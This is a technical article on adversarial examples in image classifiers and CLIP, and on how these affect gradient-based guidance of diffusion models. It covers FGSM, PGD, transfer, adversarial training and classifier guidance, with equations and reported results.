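# Adversarial examples in guided image generation and in classifiers built on pretrained models

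## Classifiers, CLIP and diffusion models

An adversarial example is an input, usually altered only slightly, for which a machine-learning model gives an output that the input's content does not justify. For example, faint changes to the pixels of a dog photograph can lead an image classifier to label it a bus. Attackers find such changes by computing the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to the image, which shows how to adjust each pixel. Guided image generation uses the same kind of derivative. While a generator produces a picture, a second model, the guide, scores how well the unfinished picture matches a request, and the derivative of that score steers the generator towards a better match. Common guides are image classifiers, models such as CLIP that compare images with text, and reward models, which developers train on human judgements to predict how much people would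 like an image. Because guidance and attacks share this calculation, a guided generator can raise the guide's score without drawing what the user asked for.

In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took a generator pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and steered it towards the class "indigo bird", a small blue songbird. The guide was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained only on clean photographs. At each step they plotted the guide's loss, which falls as the guide's probability for "indigo bird" rises, and compared it with the loss on 100 real photographs of the species. The guidance worked in one run. In another it failed even though the loss ended low. They attribute the failure to adversarial gradients, which are directions of change that raise the guide's score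 without adding the content the score is meant to measure.

### Classifiers and the input gradient

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Zbinden (2022), in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, describes classifiers as discriminative models, which approximate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. Generative models learn $p(x)$, the distribution of the images themselves, and can sample new images from it.

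The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number for each class $c$, the logit $S_c(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The usual loss for an image with correct label $y$ is the negative log-probability, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. It is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and it has no upper limit. On ImageNet, a classifier that spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 classes would have a loss of about 6.9, and one that gave the correct class 99% would have a loss of about 0.01.

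Training changes a classifier's weights, its internal parameters, while the images stay fixed. The training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Extending the same computation back to the pixels gives the input gradient, the derivative of the model's score with respect to the pixels of its input image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Attacks and guidance both use it to change the image while the weights stay fixed.

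In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used input gradients to see what a classifier had learned. Near a given image $x_0$, the score for class $c$ is approximately linear, $S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input at $x_0$. The entries of $w$ with the largest absolute values mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most. They also started from a blank image and used gradient ascent to maximise $S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, where the second term keeps pixel values small. The resulting images showed several aspects of a class mixed together.

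They climbed the logit and not the probability, for a reason that matters to guidance. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x S_c(x) - \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, \nabla_x S_k(x)$$

so a step along it can succeed by weakening the evidence for rival classes as well as by strengthening the evidence for the target. When Simonyan and colleagues tried the probability, the pictures were less clear. Classifier guidance normally uses the log-probability.

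Ordinary training optimises a classifier's outputs without directly constraining its input gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a model's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. This does not affect the gradients of the log-probabilities, but a small, high-frequency ripple can. Adding $a \sin(kx)$ to a function changes its value by at most $a$ and its slope by as much as $ak$, where $k$ can be arbitrarily large. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a classifier's input gradient points towards anything a person would recognise.

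### CLIP

A classifier with a fixed list of classes can steer a generator only towards those classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which works with any text. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$. Both output vectors with the same number of dimensions, scaled to length one. The similarity score of an image $x$ and a text $c$ is the dot product $f(x) \cdot g(c)$, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors because both have length one.

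Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step took a batch of $N$ pairs and computed the similarity of every image with every text, an $N \times N$ table in which only the $N$ diagonal entries belong to true pairs. The probability that image $i$ belongs with text $j$ is then a softmax along row $i$:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

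Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature that the model learns along with its weights. The loss averages the negative log-probability of the true partner over all rows, does the same over all columns, and takes the mean of the two. Training that pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart is called contrastive learning. Each batch had $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's own text from 32,768 candidates.

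The temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a text whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another text's gets about 148 times the probability.

CLIP can classify an image by encoding it along with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a goldfinch.", and picking the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples from the task. In 2021 their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on. Placing the label in a sentence improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label, since a word like "crane" alone may mean a bird or a machine. Averaging the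 text vectors of 80 different sentences for each class added another 3.5 points.

Later models of the same design are more accurate. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) measured the original CLIP at 77.0% on ImageNet and SigLIP 2, released in 2025, at 85.0%. SigLIP models replace the softmax over a batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) still uses contrastive image-text training and averaged 86.6% on a set of zero-shot ImageNet robustness tests. Many other systems use pretrained encoders of this family, so a weakness in one encoder can affect every system that uses it.

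The similarity $f(x) \cdot g(c)$ can guide image generation because it also has a gradient with respect to the input image. With the text held fixed, this gradient gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more similar to the text. Volkov and colleagues' accuracy figures measure how well these similarities rank real photographs, not images optimised to score highly.

### Diffusion models

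The generators that guides most often steer are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. Training begins with the opposite process. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw a noise image $\epsilon$ in which every pixel value comes independently from a standard normal distribution, and mix them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}$$

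As the time $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, $\alpha_t$ falls from one towards zero. When $\alpha_t = 0.25$, for example, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise has a weight of about 0.87. At $t = T$, almost nothing of the image remains.

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ takes the mixture and the time and learns to predict the added noise $\epsilon$. Its loss is the average squared error $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$ over many images, times and noise draws. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter text-to-image system on this loss, with the caption as an extra input.

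Predicting noise turns out to reveal the shape of the data distribution. Let $p_t(x_t)$ be the probability density of noisy images at time $t$. The gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$, points towards more probable noisy images, and the diffusion literature calls it the score. (It is a different thing from the score that a guide gives an image.) For a known clean image, $x_t$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, so the gradient of its log-density is

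$$-\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0}{\sigma_t^2} = -\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_t}$$

Averaging over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ gives the score of $p_t$. The prediction that minimises squared error is exactly such an average, and therefore, as Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, put it in slightly different notation,

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \approx -\sigma_t\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$$

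Sampling starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats a short loop. The network predicts the noise in the current image. Subtracting that noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the finished picture,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

a relation known as Tweedie's formula. The sampler then mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before to obtain $x_{t-1}$. Some samplers reuse the predicted noise, and others add some fresh random noise at each step. The early estimates are averages over many possible pictures and look blurred; they sharpen as the noise recedes. Shen and colleagues used 100 steps in their image experiments. A guide enters at this loop, where its input gradient shifts each step.

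The intermediate images look unlike the training data of a model trained only on photographs. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on clean face photographs to detect one yes-or-no attribute, then tested it on faces at each stage of a 400-step noising process. Its accuracy fell to random guessing before step 100. Accuracy rose again when they applied the classifier to the estimate $\hat{x}_0$, which is why many guidance methods score that estimate instead of the noisy image.

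Current diffusion models predict the noise, the clean image, or the difference between the two, called velocity. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared models of all three kinds whose unguided output is of similar quality. The choice of target still affects guidance, because a noise-predicting model has to divide by a number near zero to recover $\hat{x}_0$ at the start of sampling, which magnifies any error in the prediction.

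### Measuring the images

Researchers usually evaluate thousands of generated images with a few automatic measures rather than by eye. Most of these measures begin by passing the images through a pretrained network.

The Inception Score uses Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each generated image $x$ it takes the class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ and compares them with $p(y)$, their average over the whole set:

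$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big( \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big( p(y \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(y) \big) \Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The score is high when Inception labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set, and its calculation does not use real images.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does compare generated images with real ones. It takes the activations of a late layer of Inception for both sets, summarises each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

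$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big( \Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2} \big)$$

where $r$ marks the real set and $g$ the generated one. Lower is better, and strong ImageNet generators now reach about 2.

Precision measures the realism of generated images and recall measures their variety, while FID combines the two in one score. Both precision and recall use feature vectors from a pretrained network, and each vector has a neighbourhood that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, real or generated. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the neighbourhood of some real image, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the neighbourhood of some generated image. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and is the CLIP similarity of the two, often multiplied by 100.

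FID, the Inception Score and the CLIP score all rely on neural networks, so an image can fool them just as it can fool a guidance model. Ho and Salimans raised the concern that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score simply because it is adversarial against the classifiers behind them. The Inception Score is more exposed than FID because it is designed to reward confident classification, which guidance encourages. To reduce the risk of fooling the metric, Shen and colleagues guided a generator with one CLIP model (B/16) and computed the CLIP score with a larger one (L/14), so that images optimised against the first would be less likely to fool the second.

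Lee and Lee tested how far classifier accuracy alone can mislead. They guided ImageNet generators towards 143 bird species within 30 broader classes, such as goldfinch, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. They also computed FID against real photographs of the target species. Under strong guidance, the second classifier recognised the target species in 29.6% of images from DiT, which predicts noise, and 26.0% of those from JiT-H, which predicts clean images. But DiT had a worse species-level FID, 36.7 against 30.6, and its birds kept repeating the same poses and dark backgrounds. DiT also had higher precision and lower recall, so this result is better evidence of lost variety than of images without birds. Lee and Lee also surveyed 17 earlier papers on such guidance and found that only two reported a measure that could detect images drifting away from realistic ones.

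Using a separate network to judge the images helps, but it is not a complete safeguard, because adversarial examples that mislead one model often mislead others.

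## Adversarial examples and the gradient attacks that find them

Whether an image is adversarial depends on the classifier and on how far the attacker may change the image. Let $f$ be a classifier that returns the most probable class, $x$ an image whose correct label is $y$, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make. An adversarial example is an image $x' = x + \delta$, with $\delta$ in $S$, for which $f(x') \neq y$ although $y$ is still the correct label. Its pixel values must also lie in the valid range, which is 0 to 1 if 1 stands for full brightness.

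The set $S$ usually comes from a norm. Under the maximum norm, $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, no colour value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers commonly use 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet. The Euclidean norm limits the total size of the change instead, so an attacker may alter a few pixels heavily. Under either norm, the budget is meant to ensure that a person would still give the image the same label, a judgement that no formula captures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a budget of more than half the brightness range is too large, because an attacker could then turn any image uniformly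 grey, which would fool any classifier.

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants and can do. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular class $t$. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only have to change the predicted label from one dog breed to a similar one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its input gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all, and works by trial and error or through a substitute model.

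Random noise rarely does as much damage as adversarial changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. A classifier may also fail on an unusual input, such as a dog photographed from above in fog, but that isn't an adversarial example because nobody searched for an input that would fool it.

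A "fooling image" has no original to stay close to, so no perturbation budget applies. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) attacked AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, with an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, it found unrecognisable images for 45 of the 1,000 classes that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. It did better when it altered a small network that tends to draw symmetric, repeating patterns, reaching a median confidence of 88% across all classes. People could not have named the class from these pictures, though many contained a feature of it, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. A guided generator also starts from noise, so in that respect fooling images are a closer precedent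 for it than altered photographs are.

### The first attacks

Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$, in Euclidean length, for which the classifier gives $f(x + r) = l$ and $x + r$ is a valid image. Solving this exactly is too hard when $f$ is a neural network, so they used a gradient-based optimiser to minimise $c\,\lVert r \rVert + \mathrm{loss}(x + r, l)$ and tuned the constant $c$. They made AlexNet classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

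*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes a similar method from computer security. It attacks software that detects malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a number $g(x)$, which is positive for malicious files. The attack follows the gradient of $g$ downhill and, whenever the file moves further than a maximum distance from the original, brings it back within that distance. The paper also considers an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its weights. This attacker collects similar data, labels it by querying the real detector, trains a substitute on it and attacks the substitute.

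Biggio and colleagues found that following $g$ alone can lead into regions with no training data, where training does little to constrain $g$. The attack sample may then fail against the real detector. They therefore added a second term, weighted by $\lambda$, that favors samples resembling known legitimate files. Guided diffusion combines a classifier's gradient with a model of the data in a broadly similar way.

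### How small changes add up

A linear model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the score for a class is $s(x) = w \cdot x$, with one weight per colour value, so that a change $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the largest rise comes from moving every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

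$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The largest change to any pixel stays fixed at $\epsilon$ while the change in the score grows with $n$.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528. Let every weight have size 0.01 and let each value move by 8/255, about 0.031. Each value contributes only 0.0003 to the score, but together they contribute about 47. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

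$$0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.12$$

Both changes move every pixel by the same amount. The aligned change adds 47 to one logit, which multiplies the odds of that class by roughly $10^{20}$, while the other adds 0.12, which multiplies them by 1.13. On a 32 by 32 image with the same weights, the aligned change would move the score by less than 1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in whichever direction increased the classifier's loss, raised the error to 99%. The pattern of changes did not look like a 3 or a 7.

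### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but near $x$ its loss $L$ approximately is: $L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y)$. The input gradient takes the place of the weights, and the best change under a maximum-norm budget follows as before:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the loss for the correct label, takes its derivative with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each value by $\epsilon$ in that direction, clipping anything outside the valid range. Discarding the sizes of the entries loses nothing, because under the maximum norm a change to one pixel uses up none of the budget for another. In the targeted version the attacker lowers the loss for the desired class:

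$$x' = x - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" showed that a single gradient computation is enough to find an adversarial example. In its best-known example, changing pixels by a single brightness step made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

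### Projected gradient descent

The linear approximation weakens as the image moves away from $x$, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big( x^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big) \Big)$$

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
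2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Apply the projection $\Pi$, which returns any value that has left the budget to its nearest allowed value, and clip to the valid range.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 out of 255 may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and two steps of size 2 both push upwards, it goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection lowers it to 108. Later steps may bring it down further if the gradient changes sign.

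Since the loss has many local maxima, PGD might miss adversarial examples with much higher loss than those it finds. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they noted that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

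### Why classifiers are vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Modern networks use nearly linear components because these are easier to train, and in a nearly linear function of many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. This explains why one step is often enough and why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too. The explanation fits less well at larger budgets. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM's error rate on ImageNet stayed at about 63–69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 brightness steps, although a linear score would have moved sixteen times as far. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations line up less with the original gradient as the budget grows, and that some successful ones even point against it.

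A second explanation is based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, a cap holding 0.1% of the surface lies only about 0.008 from a typical point. Even if a classifier erred only inside that cap, an attacker could reach an error from most points with a tiny step in the right direction, though random steps would almost never reach one.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, though, and the training data also affect robustness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that they held mainly the patterns a robust classifier relies on. For each image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the robust classifier's internal activations matched those for the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt set gave a classifier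 with some robustness, although the images had as many pixels as before. This is evidence against high dimension being a sufficient cause of adversarial examples, but the robustness was limited. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, which trains directly on attacked images.

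Ilyas and colleagues drew a more general conclusion from their results: adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $h$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one, with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[\,y\, h(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change:

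$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \inf_{\delta \in S}\, y\, h(x + \delta) \Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone.

A small example with two independent, normally distributed measurements shows the consequences. The first averages $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $\pm 0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier gives the second measurement 40 times as much weight as the first, because the second is more reliable, and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift the pair of measurements by a distance of 0.2 cuts this classifier's accuracy to 9%. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time, and 78.8% under the same attack. The accurate classifier's gradient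 lies 83 degrees away from the line joining the two class averages, compared with 6 degrees for the other classifier's. Following the accurate classifier's gradient to turn one class into the other would therefore mostly change the second measurement.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every image looked mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary classifier predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. An image that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

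| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. In the training set for the bottom row, every visible pattern consistently pointed to the wrong class, but the classifier still learned something true about real photographs from the perturbations.

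Several researchers objected to this reading in 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that perturbations can carry faint traces of robust features. This leakage accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy reached with randomly chosen targets. It explains less when the target depends on the original class, because the robust features then point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. Good test accuracy after training on mislabelled images is therefore weaker evidence for features in the perturbations than it first seems. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues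 accepted that such examples exist but held that non-robust features are enough to keep classifiers vulnerable.

Crawford and colleagues have since measured how common each kind is. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, reasoning that the copies would share what they learn from the data but not their individual quirks. A perturbation that leaves the copies' answers unchanged is therefore probably a bug. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a sizable share of the successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, and most attacks at larger budgets used non-robust features. Random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes also separated the two. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while examples built to fool only one network kept theirs 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of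 the time.

For guidance, the feature account means that a classifier's gradient can point along a non-robust feature even when training has worked as intended.

### Transfer

An adversarial example transfers when it is made against one model and also misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed MNIST digits to fool one small network, and a smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger Gaussian noise caused no errors in the smaller network. Examples made against the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, so transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. They also found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

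Non-robust features may explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data will tend to pick up the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed, relabelled images they had made against a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran designed adversarial examples not to transfer, and other models could not learn to classify from them, which also fits this explanation.

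When adversarial examples transfer between models, an attacker does not need the target's weights. For instance, an attacker can compute adversarial examples on a publicly available CLIP encoder and use them against a system built on it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Where ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ with a low average loss on clean images, Mądry and colleagues minimise the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

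$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

In each training step, PGD approximates the inner maximum by perturbing the images to raise the loss under the current weights. The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images, and runs PGD again for the next batch. Seven PGD steps require seven gradient computations before each weight update.

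Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples. On MNIST this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, for larger perturbations, networks trained on FGSM examples learned the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

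Their own CIFAR-10 classifier scored 87.3% on clean images, whereas the same wide architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. It scored 64.2% on attacks transferred from an independently trained robust copy and 86.0% on those from an ordinarily trained copy. Small networks trained against strong attacks predicted the same class for every image, although they classified well after ordinary training.

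Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust model for each data set scored as follows.

| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
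| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On ImageNet, the average robust model was 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary model of the same architecture. The newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024.

Accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more errors. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-100 model in the table at 42.25% after a further attack tailored to its defence. The top ImageNet model uses the same defence, a modification called MeanSparse added after training, so its 62.12% may be slightly too high.

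Robustness within a budget is also a poor guide to how a classifier handles images outside it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that two of the classifiers would confidently put in different classes. They chose 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people which of the two classes each one showed. Every classifier agreed with individual people about half the time (48.6–51.3%). The average across classifiers had to be near 50%, because each answer matched exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers, but one classifier could have done much better than the others, and none did. People agreed with each other far more often, with the majority answer of the other participants matching a person's own answer 85.0–86.8% of the time.

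Testing 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures gives a fairer comparison. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This matters when an adversarially trained classifier guides an image generator, because the generator changes its image by far more than 4/255.

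## How a pretrained model guides a generator

A diffusion model trained on ImageNet can return a goldfinch, a bus or a loaf of bread. To draw only goldfinches, the sampler needs the score of the noisy images that come from goldfinch photographs, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid y)$, where $y$ is the request. Bayes' rule expresses that density through the unguided one:

$$p_t(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p_t(x_t)\, p_t(y \mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

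Here $p_t(y \mid x_t)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right label for the clean picture behind $x_t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $p(y)$ drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the image:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(y \mid x_t)$$

The generator already supplies the unconditional score. The other term is the input gradient of a classifier, so a guide that estimates $p_t(y \mid x_t)$ can steer a generator that never saw a label. Since the predicted noise is $-\sigma_t$ times the score, adding the guide's term to the score means subtracting it from the predicted noise:

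$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - w\, \sigma_t\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(y \mid x_t)$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule corresponds to $w = 1$, and $w = 0$ switches the guide off. A factor in front of the gradient of a logarithm acts as an exponent, because $w \nabla \log p = \nabla \log p^w$, so guidance aims at the density

$$\tilde p(x) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^w$$

Suppose two pictures are equally probable without guidance, and the guide gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the requested class. At $w = 1$ the first picture becomes 1.5 times as probable as the second, and at $w = 10$ about 58 times. A large $w$ therefore concentrates sampling on the pictures that the guide most confidently assigns to that class, which reduces variety.

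### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made this method work on ImageNet. They left the generator unchanged and trained a separate classifier on images with the kind of noise found during sampling. Such a noise-aware guide estimates $p_t(y \mid x_t)$ directly at every noise level.

Many samplers draw the next image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, both of which the generator supplies. Bayes' rule requires multiplying this distribution by the classifier's probability for $y$. Close to $\mu$, the log-probability is roughly linear, with slope $g = \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$. (The fast gradient sign method relies on the same approximation.) Multiplying a normal density by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean, so the guided step is

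$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + w\, \Sigma\, g,\; \Sigma)$$

The approximation improves as the sampling steps get smaller, because $\Sigma$ shrinks and the classifier's log-probability curves less over the range each step covers. Samplers that add no new noise use the formula for $\hat\epsilon$ instead.

A scale of 1 turned out to be too weak for a generator trained without labels. The classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50% for the requested class, yet the pictures did not show that class when Dhariwal and Nichol looked at them. Raising the scale to 10 brought the probability close to 100%, and pictures meant to show corgis then looked like corgis. They measured the effect of the scale on 256 by 256 pixel images:

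| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | no guide | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | no guide | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
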